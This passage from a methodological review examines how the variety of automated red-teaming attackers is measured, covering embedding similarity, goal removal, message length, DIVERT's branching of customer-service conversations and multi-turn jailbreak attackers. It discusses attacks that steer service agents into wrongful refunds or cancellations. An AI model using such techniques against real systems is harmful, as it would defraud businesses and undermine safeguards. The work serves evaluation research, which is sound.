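In every combination, changing the goal lowers the similarity more than changing the strategy does. The gap is widest in the first row, where changing the goal lowers the similarity by 0.370 and changing the strategy lowers it by 0.068, a more than fivefold difference. In the last row, changing the goal has only 2.3 times the effect of changing the strategy.

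The first row also shows how much of the distance comes from wording. Two attacks with the same goal and strategy have a similarity of 0.717, or a distance of 0.283. When the strategies differ, the distance is 0.351, so about four-fifths of it would remain if the strategy were the same. This may also be true of the distances measured in DIVERT, which have no same-strategy baseline.

Topic is most misleading when a score pools messages with many different goals. An attacker that fills in the same template for every goal will look varied because the goals are varied. At a single junction, all the candidates are supposed to have the same intent, so topic should matter less. But a candidate that drifts from that intent has a large advantage. If the customer is supposed to be asking for a refund, a message asking whether the shop sells toasters would probably score as more dissimilar than every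 candidate that stays on the subject.

### Taking the goal out of the embedding

One remedy is to remove the part of the embedding that encodes the goal before measuring similarity. Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, one for the customer's errand and one for her approach:

- Kettle refund, "you promised me by phone": (4, 3)
- Kettle refund, "the parcel came late": (4, −3)
- Flight refund, "you promised me by phone": (−4, 3)

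The two kettle messages have a cosine similarity of (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28. The two promise messages have a similarity of (−16 + 9) / 25 = −0.28, so the measure gives more weight to the shared errand than to the shared approach. If we set the first number in each embedding to zero, the embeddings become (0, 3), (0, −3) and (0, 3). The similarity is then 1 for the two promise messages and −1 for the two kettle messages.

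In a real embedding, the goal isn't confined to one number, so a program has to find the directions that encode it. Beutel and colleagues did this because their attacker kept reusing a pattern, such as a request for a satirical article, with a different harmful subject each time. They embedded an example request for every goal in the training batch and treated the space that these embeddings span as the goal subspace. They then subtracted the part of each attack that lies in that space:

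$$\phi_{\text{style}}(p) = \phi(p) - \phi(p)P$$

Here $\phi(p)$ is the embedding of attack $p$, and the matrix $P$ projects embeddings onto the goal subspace. The part of the embedding outside this subspace should reflect style and tactics.

The choice of measure affected which attacker looked more varied. When Beutel and colleagues rewarded only differences in style, the attacker's average style diversity on harmful requests was 0.48, compared with 0.38 when they rewarded overall differences. On the ordinary measure, the attacker rewarded for style scored lower, at 0.14 against 0.15. Neither gap is large relative to the variation between three training runs. Even with the goal removed, the score may not match a reader's impression. Beutel and colleagues write that another method's attacks scored as fairly diverse but looked much the same.

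Song and colleagues use a method called LEACE, which takes a collection of attacks labelled by goal and adjusts their embeddings so that no linear predictor (a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding) can recover the goal. After the adjustment, the average embedding is the same for every goal.

They applied it to ten attackers, scoring each by half the average cosine distance between its messages. ADV-LLM, an earlier attacker that sends a single message, scored 0.3049 on AdvBench when they pooled its attacks on all the goals, but only 0.0042 after they removed the goal. The second score corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about 0.99, so ADV-LLM's messages were almost identical except for their subject.

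The pooled score hid this because 99.8% of the pairs it compares have different goals, as there are 520 goals with ten attacks on each. Before the removal, ADV-LLM appeared about four-fifths as varied as Song and colleagues' own attacker, which scored 0.3723. Afterwards, ADV-LLM scored 0.0042 and their attacker scored 0.3633.

The exact AdvBench figures are hard to interpret, however. Song and colleagues computed them with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose embeddings contain 384 numbers. Removing all linear traces of 520 goals can take up to 519 directions, so a complete removal would probably leave nothing to compare. Most of the scores are well above zero, so the method must have removed less than that. HarmBench, another public list of harmful requests, avoids this problem because Song and colleagues used only 159 goals from it. There, ADV-LLM's pooled score fell from 0.3083 to 0.0889, still the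 lowest of the ten. The conclusion that ADV-LLM reuses a template holds, but 0.0889 is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than 0.0042.

Removing the goal can also raise a score. When Song and colleagues compared only attacks on the same AdvBench goal, the score of TROJail, another attacker, rose from 0.2432 to 0.3500. The attacks' embeddings had a large part in common, and removing it made the remaining differences count for more, as with the two kettle messages. Scores before and after removal are therefore on different scales, so it is safer to compare attackers within one scale than to treat a rise or fall as an amount of variety gained or lost.

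Song and colleagues acknowledge that some information about the goal may remain after the removal. Suppose half of the kettle messages then have the value 1 in some position and half have −1, while all the flight messages have 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear predictor can't separate them. A predictor that squares the value can separate them perfectly, and the differences still affect cosine similarity.

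The method can also remove too much. If an attacker uses role-play for only one goal, role-play helps identify that goal, so LEACE removes it too. The score would then exclude variety that comes from matching the approach to the goal.

*PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a simpler measure that may have a similar effect. It takes the embedding of each successful attack, subtracts the embedding of the seed prompt the attacker started from, and measures how far apart the resulting vectors are. If a seed and its attack have the same subject, much of that subject should cancel out. The measure requires no labels, but it also cancels out whatever else the attack kept from its seed.

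### Longer messages look more alike

A tester can keep topic from skewing the similarity score by comparing only messages with the same goal. Tava did this in the experiment with a learning defender, which gives the closest look at how an attacker's range of messages narrows and also shows how message length can distort the measurement.

Tava trained the same pair of models three times, with different random seeds. The attacker was a model with 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-14B), and the defender was the smaller Phi-4-mini. Each of the 12 rounds included two updates of the attacker and one of the defender. After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight messages for each of 26 AdvBench goals that it had not trained on. Tava embedded the messages, computed the average cosine distance between those with the same goal, and compared it with the distance before training:

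$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

ADR stands for attack diversity retention, and $d_b(u)$ is the average distance for goal $b$ after $u$ updates. An ADR of 1 means that the messages are as spread out as they were at the start. Before training began, Tava decided to count a run as narrowed if ADR and its whole 95% interval were below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective.

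| Run | ADR after 12 rounds (95% interval) | ADR matched for length (95% interval) | First-try success, before and after | Average length in characters, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 (0.61–0.84) | 4%, 85% | 217, 410 |
| 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 (0.54–0.75) | 0%, 58% | 222, 258 |
| 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 (0.65–0.80) | 0%, 77% | 209, 431 |

All three runs met the criterion after 12 rounds, having lost 37% to 39% of their original spread. The success rate rose steadily at the same time, so a tester who looked only at that would have missed the loss. Tava measured success against the original, untrained defender, so the rise doesn't depend on how well the defender learned.

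The narrowing was uneven. In one run, ADR rose to 1.66 after two updates, and in another it stayed above 1 for eight updates. No run met the criterion at the four-round or eight-round check. Someone who stopped the test early could have concluded that training made the attacker more varied.

Length complicates the result because longer messages tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava sorted pairs of the untrained attacker's messages by length, the shortest third were on average between 0.239 and 0.261 apart, while the longest third were only 0.196 to 0.208 apart. In two runs, the attacker's messages roughly doubled in length, which would have lowered ADR even if their ideas had stayed just as varied.

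To check this, Tava sorted the pairs into three length bands and compared distances within each band. This raised the final figures to between 0.68 and 0.72, which accounts for about a fifth of the measured loss. The adjustment is incomplete because the top band has no upper limit, so it can still group messages of very different lengths. In runs 1 and 3, at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs were in that band for the second half of training. Length is unlikely to explain the whole loss, though, because in run 2 the messages grew by only 16% and ADR fell as far as in the other runs.

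With length matching, the intervals stay below 1 but extend above 0.75. The evidence that the attacker's variety fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that it fell by a full quarter.

ADR also doesn't show how many approaches the attacker still uses. Tava sorted the successful training attacks into seven families by matching each attack to the closest family description in embedding space. After the last update, 79% of the successes in run 1 framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical. In run 3, this family made up 32% of successes, and three others made up 17% to 30% each. Yet ADR was 0.64 in run 1 and 0.62 in run 3. A defender trained on run 3 would apparently have faced a much wider range of attacks than the score suggests, although the labels come from the same embedding model as ADR and nobody checked them by hand.

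Tava ended training after 12 rounds, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that all three runs had recently fallen below the threshold. Stopping then makes the intervals look more certain than they are. Tava also did not score the held-out test goals. The experiment had no comparison with a defender that didn't learn, so it can't show whether training the two models together caused the narrowing. Each attack was a single message, so the result may not carry over to conversations.

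Beutel and colleagues found the opposite effect of length. Their attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they introduced a penalty for long messages. Both findings can be true, because unrelated padding makes two messages less similar, while lengthening a fictional frame they share makes them more similar. A tester who picks the least similar candidate can check whether the selected messages are consistently longer or shorter than the rejected ones. If they are, the program may be selecting for length.

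### A small detail can decide the outcome

Cosine similarity can also understate a difference in substance when a candidate message changes one fact and leaves the rest alone. In DIVERT's airline example, an insurance confirmation number was enough to make the target wrongly cancel a booking. The number adds only a few characters to a message otherwise about the same booking, so it may barely change the embedding. Nakash and colleagues' program did select that message, but the cosine score does not measure what a piece of evidence allows the target to do.

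Several studies have tested how embeddings handle details of this kind. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested numbers, using 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. For example, a question might ask who owns over 15% of a company, with the answers that Alice owns 20% or that Alice owns 5%. If an embedding captures the number well, the correct answer should be closer to the question. Across 13 embedding models and various number formats, it was closer 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. All-MiniLM-L6-v2, which DIVERT uses, scored 50.6% on the basic version and at most 52.5% in any format. Larger models did better on some formats, up to 74% on decimals such as 0.8, but the best score on ordinary whole numbers up to 999 was 53.7%.

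This test is harder than a selection program's task because the embedding has to capture that 20 is more than 15, whereas a selection program only needs 20 and 5 to be far apart. Still, the result is a bad sign for the kettle test, which depends entirely on whether the parcel arrived 27 or 41 days ago.

Cosine similarity can miss negation, as an example in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) shows. People rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent to "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight of nine embedding models scored a negated version of the DNA sentence as closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored the two equally. One model gave the negation 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

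The example is worse than average. Cao compared each negated sentence in a larger set with other sentences that people had rated for similarity to the original. The negation was nearer to the original than a close paraphrase was in about 23% of cases, nearer than a roughly equivalent sentence in about 52%, and nearer than an unrelated sentence in over 99%. In these embeddings, a negation is therefore about as similar to the original as a loose paraphrase is.

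Other studies also show that embedding similarity can miss negation. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested embedding models with controlled edits. Negations and antonyms caused the most errors, while replacing a word with a more general one caused the fewest. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", but 0.98 to its negation.

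*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) reports the test closest to the choice a selection program makes. A language model produced two versions of each of 8,327 passages: a near copy with one fact changed, such as beryllium in place of magnesium, and a complete rewrite with all the facts intact. The near copies had an average similarity of 0.992 to the originals, compared with 0.827 for the rewrites, and the near copy was closer in 99.58% of cases. If these had been candidates at a junction, a program that picks the least similar one would almost always have chosen the rewrite, which changed no facts.

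The rewrites were on average five times as long as the originals, which explains some of the gap, because similarity was lower for rewrites that had grown more. But even among the quarter that had grown least, the near copy scored an average of 0.12 higher. The originals were also about 115 words long, so one changed fact was a small part of the text. In a one-line customer reply, it would be a larger part and would probably lower the similarity more.

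*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) raises a more basic objection to tests like these. People usually reverse a statement by adding or swapping a word, but restate it by writing a new sentence. In the paper's examples, shared words made up on average about 72% of all the different words in an original and its reversal, but only 6% in an original and its faithful restatement. A test that compares reversals with restatements therefore can't distinguish an embedding that misses the reversal from one that mostly responds to shared words. A fair test also needs reversals written in new words and restatements that reuse the original's words.

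In such a balanced test, the probability that the score ranks a statement that agrees with the original above one that reverses it ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, depending on the embedding model and its settings. Guessing would give 0.5. Some embeddings are evidently much better at making this distinction than the unbalanced tests suggest, while others can't make it at all.

The objection matters for judging embeddings, but it doesn't help a tester who uses them to pick messages. If people and language models usually make decisive changes with small edits, the edited candidates will share most of their words with the original and score as similar, whatever the reason. Adding Self-BLEU to the score, as Tan and colleagues do, can't fix this, because a slightly edited message counts as a near copy on both measures.

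*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) explains why the problem is hard to remove. An embedding represents everything about a sentence as a single direction, and cosine similarity reduces two directions to one number. That number has to reflect the topic as well as who did what to whom, which word an adjective belongs to and what a "not" applies to. As the title indicates, training an embedding model to respond to such details makes it worse at general search.

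Adeola found a similar trade-off. After training on pairs of rewrites and altered copies, the model ranked the two correctly in 29% of cases, up from 0.4%, but it became worse at finding texts with the same content in a large collection. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also trains on contrasting examples, to make embeddings respond more strongly to negation and hedging. Worse search may not matter to a tester, since the program only compares a few candidates. However, a model trained to respond to negation won't necessarily respond to a confirmation number.

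Nakash and colleagues suggest trying measures other than cosine similarity. One option would be to compare the facts in a message separately from its wording. For the kettle test, a language model could record any claims in each candidate about the delivery date, the kettle's condition or an earlier promise, and the program could prefer a candidate that changes one of these. "The kettle never works but I use it" would then rank well above the dust message. But the tester would have to list the relevant facts in advance, and the program would not reward a customer for finding a loophole that wasn't on the list.

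## Does a different next message lead to a different conversation?

In the kettle conversation, the target asks whether anything is wrong with the kettle. Suppose the program selects a candidate in which the customer, instead of answering, complains that she has shopped there for nine years, has never returned anything, and expected better. This message has almost nothing in common with the original. The target apologises and repeats its question. She says the kettle works but she never uses it, and the target declines the refund. The conversation has returned to its original course, one exchange late.

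Now suppose the junction is the turn where she gives her order number, and one candidate is the original message with two digits swapped. Most similarity measures would rate the two messages as nearly identical. But the new number belongs to another of her orders, a toaster that arrived six days ago, so the target refunds the toaster and nothing after the junction matches the original conversation.

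A program that picks the least similar candidate would favour messages like the complaint and pass over the wrong order number. If such cases are common, selection produces local diversity with little trajectory diversity. Nakash and colleagues tested whether the differences in DIVERT's messages also make the rest of the conversation different.

### Continuing all three candidates

DIVERT normally continues only the selected candidate. For this test, Nakash and colleagues continued every candidate from the same junction and compared each new suffix with the original conversation's suffix. They report results for 1,200 continuations, 400 in each domain. The message scores below come from their larger set of 4,500 candidates, so the message and suffix scores may not cover the same junctions.

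| Domain | Text compared with the original | Least similar candidate | Middle candidate | Most similar candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Message | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.816 |
| Airline | Suffix | 0.741 | 0.797 | 0.851 |
| Retail | Message | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.809 |
| Retail | Suffix | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.841 |
| Telecom | Message | 0.710 | 0.774 | 0.827 |
| Telecom | Suffix | 0.752 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
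| All | Message | 0.711 | 0.769 | 0.817 |
| All | Suffix | 0.743 | 0.799 | 0.849 |

In every domain, less similar messages had less similar suffixes. Nakash and colleagues conclude that their criterion is "not only local to the next user utterance".

Sorting guaranteed the order of the message scores, so the order of the suffix scores is better evidence. If the choice of message had no effect on the suffix, each of the six possible orders would be equally likely in each domain, and the chance of all three domains showing the expected order would be 1 in 216.

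The gap in similarity between the least and most similar candidates is 0.106 for both their messages and their suffixes, which also supports DIVERT. If conversations usually returned to their old course, as in the complaint example, the gap should be smaller for suffixes. It is smaller in the telecom tasks (0.105, compared with 0.117 for messages), but slightly larger in the airline tasks (0.110, compared with 0.095).

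As with the messages, a random candidate is the fairer baseline. Mean suffix similarity is 0.797 for a random candidate and 0.743 for the selected one.

All of this assumes that "suffix" means the conversation after the new message, but Nakash and colleagues don't say whether they left that message out. If they included it, the order they found would be partly due to text they had already sorted by similarity. They also give no confidence intervals, and the number of junctions is unclear because 400 continuations can't be divided evenly among three candidates.

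### How much of the difference is the new message itself?

Suppose the suffix did include the new message, and everything after it stayed exactly the same. We can estimate the resulting similarity by scoring each turn separately and averaging. With five turns, of which only the first differs, the selected candidate's suffix would score

$$\frac{0.711 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1}{5} = 0.942.$$

The measured score is 0.743. The same calculation for other lengths shows how much depends on the amount of text compared.

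| Turns compared | Least similar candidate | Most similar candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.711 | 0.817 | 0.106 |
| 2 | 0.856 | 0.909 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.963 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.971 | 0.982 | 0.011 |
| Measured suffix | 0.743 | 0.849 | 0.106 |

The measured scores are close to those for a single turn. The new message alone could explain them only if it made up between 83% and 89% of the compared text. This could happen if most suffixes were very short or if the encoder, the model that computes the embeddings, processed only the beginning of each suffix.

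The second possibility is a real one. Nakash and colleagues used the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for the messages, and they name no other encoder for the suffixes. Its model card, Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, describes it as an encoder for sentences and short paragraphs. By default, it cuts off text after 256 word pieces (whole words or fragments of words), which is roughly 200 English words. The limit may depend on how a program loads the encoder. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, a user, luciancap001, noticed that a settings change had raised the limit to 512 in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces.

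Both limits are small compared with the length of a branch. In the airline tasks, the target generates an average of 3,273 tokens per branch. Some of these may be hidden reasoning that would not appear in the conversation, but the visible text would have to be no more than about a thirteenth of the total to fit within 256 pieces, even without the customer's messages.

If the encoder did cut the suffixes off, it would process only the new message, the target's reply and perhaps one more exchange. The complaint would then count as a large change in the conversation, because the text would be cut off around the point where the conversation returned to its old course. A refund at the end of a long conversation would not affect the score. The test would measure only what happened just after the junction, which is little more than local diversity.

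Even so, the new message probably doesn't account for the whole result. If all of a candidate's 108.68 tokens end up in the message, it fills about 42% of a 256-piece window. Had everything else in the window stayed the same, the suffix similarity would be

$$1 - 0.42 \times (1 - 0.711) \approx 0.88,$$

and the gap between candidates would be about 0.045. The measured similarity is lower and the measured gap more than twice as large. An embedding of a long text is not an average of scores for its turns, so this estimate is rough. It does suggest that the text after the new message also changed, and that it changed more when the message was less similar to the original.

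The scores also don't show that conversations drift back towards the original. The suffix scores are all about 0.03 higher than the message scores, but this small increase in similarity may be due to length. Tava found that longer attack messages tended to have more similar embeddings, and a suffix is usually longer than a message.

### How much would a rerun have differed anyway?

The simulator runs at temperature 0.7, so even when a snapshot is restored and the next message is identical, the customer may phrase her next answer differently, and the target may respond to the difference. Nakash and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to restore the snapshot, keep the original message and run the rest again. If those reruns also had a suffix similarity of about 0.80, a random candidate would have changed the text no more than rerunning the original message does.

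One ablation of DIVERT came close to this control. It reopened conversations at the junction and let the ordinary simulator answer again. The DIVERT paper counts the failures in these runs but does not report how similar the suffixes were.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how early identical runs diverge. They collected 60,000 runs of agents that fix bugs in real software, compared pairs with the same model, settings and task, and found the first token at which each pair differed. For one agent, DeepSWE-preview, the median was the fifth token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. Runs still diverge at temperature 0 because a server's calculations can vary slightly with rounding and with how it groups requests. *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn service tasks, also describes small differences at temperature 0 growing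 into different trajectories.

In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs at temperature 0 started with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed the problem. As with the swapped digits in the order number, a tiny difference in text came before a large difference in outcome. But a single pair of runs can't show that those words caused the outcome, because chance continued to affect both runs afterwards. The same is true of a branch that ends differently from its original.

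Runs whose text diverges early can still reach the same result. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that another agent, Devstral-2, solved 49.1% of the tasks in all five attempts and 76.2% in at least one, so it failed the remaining 23.8% every time. About 73% of tasks therefore had the same outcome in all five of its attempts, as did about 63% for DeepSWE-preview, even though the text of the runs diverged almost immediately.

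In some tests, outcomes hardly vary. *ContractBench (2026)*, which tests agents in a controlled environment with a simulated clock, found that 86.6% of model-task combinations had the same outcome in all three runs at temperature 0. Most of the remaining variation came from eight tasks. If customer service tasks varied this little, a branch with a new outcome would be strong evidence that the message had an effect. But ContractBench removes sources of randomness that DIVERT keeps, such as sampling above temperature 0.

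A stable overall success rate would be weaker evidence of stable conversations, because new failures in one run may offset new successes. *MM-ToolSandBox (2026)* reports three complete reruns, each with a new simulated user, in which the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. In the software tests, DeepSWE-preview's success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, yet more than a third of its tasks had mixed outcomes over five attempts.

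This variation limits what DIVERT's suffix scores can show. Chance should lower the similarity of all three candidates' suffixes by about the same amount, so it could explain why the scores are near 0.8 rather than 0.95, but not why the least similar candidate has the lowest score in every domain. That ranking suggests that either the messages affected the later text or the scores included the messages themselves.

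### Text can change when the outcome doesn't

A message can also change the wording of later turns without changing the course of the conversation. If the customer says the courier lost her parcel, the target will probably say it is sorry to hear about the delay, and it may mention the delay again when it declines the refund. A less similar message would then produce a less similar suffix, as in DIVERT's test, even if the target made the same decision every time.

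To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to compare what the target did as well as what it wrote. Three branches of the kettle conversation show how conversations can match in text, actions or outcome but differ in another of the three.

| Branch | Customer's message | Target's tool calls | Final database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about loyalty | Very different | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Courier story, which the target checks and rejects | Very different | An extra check of the delivery record | Unchanged |
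| Order number with two digits swapped | Almost identical | A lookup of a different order, then a refund | A new refund |

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured these layers separately. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1. For every pair of runs, Yagubyan counted how many tool names would have to be added, removed or replaced to turn one sequence of calls into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1 to get the similarity. If one run only looks up an order and another looks it up and issues a refund, the sequences differ by one call out of two, so their similarity is 0.5.

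The average similarity was 0.87 for the tool sequences and 0.69 for the tool arguments, such as names, dates and search terms. The final replies matched exactly in fewer than 5% of cases, even when the tool sequences were identical. Ordinary reruns of the same agent can therefore produce different text while using the same tools in the same order, and a text-based score would count that difference as variety.

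Yagubyan also found that agents with more consistent tool sequences succeeded more often (90.2% against 61.2%), while the consistency of the arguments had no clear relation to success. It would be risky for a tester to ignore arguments on the basis of this result, because part of the link between tool sequences and success is built into the scoring. A run that skipped a necessary tool counted as a failure by definition. Differences such as "Alice" and "alice" did no harm in these tasks, but in the kettle conversation one wrong digit in an argument produces a refund for the wrong item.

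Different actions can also lead to the same result. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching through several documents. Depending on the model, the ten runs on a question contained an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences. Accuracy was lower on questions where a model used at least four sequences, but GPT-5 still answered 53.1% of them correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 64.7%. Hard questions tend to produce both more searching and more mistakes, which explains some of the drop. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the relationship between the number of sequences and accuracy disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and became weak for GPT-5 and Llama.

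Some evidence also comes from customer service. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research questions, using temperature 0 wherever the model allowed it. The agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and success was less consistent than either the kinds of action or their order. Part of that difference comes from the measures. Each task's outcome score is $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of successful runs, and these scores are averaged over all the tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on a task scores 0.36, although any two of its attempts have a 68% chance of ending the same way. The formula sets the score to 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time, while the scores for actions have no such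 adjustment. Outcomes therefore look less stable relative to actions than they would if all the scores measured plain agreement.

Rabanser and colleagues also had a language model reword each task with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments while keeping all the facts. In τ-bench, they told the simulated customer to write in the same style throughout the conversation. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench's airline tasks, but several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that customer service tasks leave fewer ways to fail, because a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls.

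This is a reason to expect the complaint to be a common case in tasks like DIVERT's, at least when a candidate changes only the wording. It isn't proof, because two sets of conversations can have the same success rate but fail on different tasks. Some of DIVERT's candidates also change more than the wording, such as the one with the insurance confirmation number in the airline example.

Research on how well simulators imitate people also distinguishes between single turns and whole conversations. In *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, Bernard and Balog (2024) represent each message by its purpose instead of its words. They compare turns by which user actions tend to follow each system action, and conversations by the order of actions from start to finish. The turn-level measure excludes everything before the system's latest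 action, so two simulators could match on it even if their conversations unfold differently.

Embeddings can still be useful for detecting a change in outcome. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) ran agents 50 times per task and kept only tasks with both successes and failures. They embedded each action and each response from the environment separately, then averaged the embeddings over the run. Using about 33 runs labelled as successes or failures, they computed an average success and an average failure, and compared each new run with both by cosine similarity. On a customer service benchmark, this method ranked a random success above a random failure 85–90% of the time, depending on the model.

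The labels make a large difference because DIVERT gives a suffix at a distance of 0.25 from the original the same score whether it lies toward known failures or toward other successes. A program already checks the outcome of each finished conversation, so a tester could add these labels with little extra work. Embedding each step separately would also avoid most of the truncation, although averaging the step embeddings discards their order.

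### The missing experiment

A better test would restore the same snapshot several times with each of four messages:

- the original message, to measure how much the rest of the conversation varies by chance;
- a new answer from the ordinary simulator, to measure the effect of sampling the customer's message again;
- a random one of the three candidates, to measure the effect of the instruction to challenge the target;
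- the least similar candidate, to measure the effect of selection.

Each rerun would need a new random seed, because DIVERT's snapshots include the seed and, on some servers, a rerun with the original message could replay the stored conversation. The program would exclude the junction message from the comparison, embed each later turn separately, and record the tool calls, their arguments and the final state of the database.

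To separate the effect of a message from chance, the tester can compare the distance between two groups of reruns with the distances inside each group:

$$\Delta = D_{01} - \frac{D_{00} + D_{11}}{2}$$

Here $D_{00}$ is the average distance between reruns with the original message, $D_{11}$ is the average distance between reruns with the new message, and $D_{01}$ is the average distance between a rerun with the original message and a rerun with the new one. If these are 0.20, 0.24 and 0.26, then $\Delta$ is 0.04, so most of the 0.26 would have appeared without a new message. This calculation requires at least two continuations per candidate. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency (2026)* proposes another measure of how far an agent's runs diverge when they start from identical histories, which could describe the variation within each group of reruns.

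The outcomes need repeated runs too. If a target wrongly grants 10% of refunds whatever the customer says, one branch in ten will end in a failure that the original conversation didn't show, even though the new message didn't cause it. If the courier story raises the failure rate from 10% to 40%, ten reruns of each message at a single junction would give a standard error of about 18 percentage points on the 30-point difference, too large for a firm conclusion. Across 50 junctions with the same rates, the standard error would fall to about 2.6 points. The junctions should come from many different tasks, because results from the same task are likely to be similar.

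The most useful comparison is between the least similar candidate and a random one. If choosing the least similar candidate changed the later text but not the tool calls or the final database, the added variety would be of little use to a tester. If it changed the target's actions more than a random choice did, that would much better support the claim that the criterion affects more than the next message.

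Running four messages ten times each at 50 junctions would produce 2,000 branches, compared with the 1,200 continuations in DIVERT's own test. At 3,273 target tokens per branch and $10 per million output tokens, the target's output would cost about $65.

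## How can variety be measured and rewarded over whole conversations?

Rerunning branches from one junction shows whether a single message changed what came after it. A tester with a hundred finished conversations also needs to know how much they repeat one another, and the answer depends on what she compares. Suppose one kettle customer mentions a promised refund and then tells the courier story, while another does so in the reverse order. The two conversations differ at every turn but contain the same arguments.

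Researchers who build multi-turn attackers have measured variety in at least five ways, which can rank the same attackers differently. These differences matter more when researchers use a measure as a reward, because the attacker then learns to produce whatever raises the score.

### Between conversations or within one

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TROJail*, compare messages that occupy the same turn in different conversations. They run an attacker several times on the same goal and embed its messages. Then they compare all the first messages with one another, all the second messages with one another, and so on. For one goal, the score is

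$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{2}{n_t(n_t-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{1-\cos(e_{i,t},\, e_{j,t})}{2}$$

Here $e_{i,t}$ is the embedding of the attacker's message at turn $t$ of conversation $i$, $n_t$ is the number of conversations that reach turn $t$, and $T$ is the number of turns that at least two conversations reach. The final score is the average over all goals. Because the formula halves the cosine distance, identical messages score 0 and messages whose embeddings are at right angles score 0.5. A high score means that an attacker with the same goal sends different messages at the same turn in different conversations.

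Every turn has the same weight, however many conversations reach it. TROJail's conversations end as soon as an attack succeeds. If eight out of ten succeed with the first message, the single pair of second messages, from the two attempts that had not worked yet, counts as much as the 45 pairs of first messages. The later turns therefore add noise and come mostly from the harder attempts.

An attacker can also repeat itself within a conversation. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, noticed this in a model they had not yet trained. When the target steered the conversation somewhere safer, the model tended to send almost the same message again. Their measure, cross-turn diversity, compares every pair of attacker messages in one conversation of $T$ messages:

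$$C = \frac{2}{T(T-1)} \sum_{j<k} \big(1 - \cos(e_j, e_k)\big)$$

They average this over all conversations with at least two messages. The score measures whether the attacker changes its message as the conversation goes on, but it can be based on very little text. After training, the median successful conversation had only two attacker messages, and so only one pair.

A high score isn't always a good sign, either. Feng and colleagues also found that their untrained model drifted from the harmful goal towards harmless requests. This drift would raise the score because it makes later messages less similar to earlier ones.

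### The conversation as a single text

A program can avoid matching up turns by joining all the messages and computing one embedding for the result. Rafiei Asl, Narula and colleagues (2025), in *NEXUS*, do this for an attacker's successful conversations. This makes it easy to compare conversations of different lengths, although the embedding model may cut off the end of a long one, as it may have done with DIVERT's suffixes. They print the score as

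$$1 - \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i>j} \cos\big(\phi(x_i), \phi(x_j)\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the joined text of conversation $i$ and $N$ is the number of conversations.

The printed formula can't be the one they used. It sums over each of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs once but divides by $N^2$. Ten identical conversations form 45 pairs with a similarity of 1, so they score 1 − 45/100 = 0.55, when they should score 0. In general, $N$ identical conversations score $(N+1)/(2N)$, which is 0.75 for two conversations and 0.505 for a hundred. If two attackers each repeated a single conversation, the one with fewer successes would therefore score as more varied.

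Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the formula always gives more than 0.5. But Rafiei Asl and colleagues report scores of 0.28 to 0.38 for their attacker. They probably calculated 1 minus the ordinary average over all pairs, in which case a score of 0.35 means an average similarity of 0.65.

### Plans and strategies

Some attackers write a plan before the conversation starts, and a program can compare the plans. In *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a planner writes up to 50 plans for each goal, in five batches of ten. Each plan sets out a persona, a context, an overall approach and an outline of the turns. The planner has the earlier batches in its prompt, so it can avoid repeating them.

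Rahman and colleagues score the plans by averaging over pairs, using the similarity of their embeddings. In its simplest form, such a score for $m$ plans $s_1, \dots, s_m$ would be

$$1 - \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos\big(\phi(s_i), \phi(s_j)\big)$$

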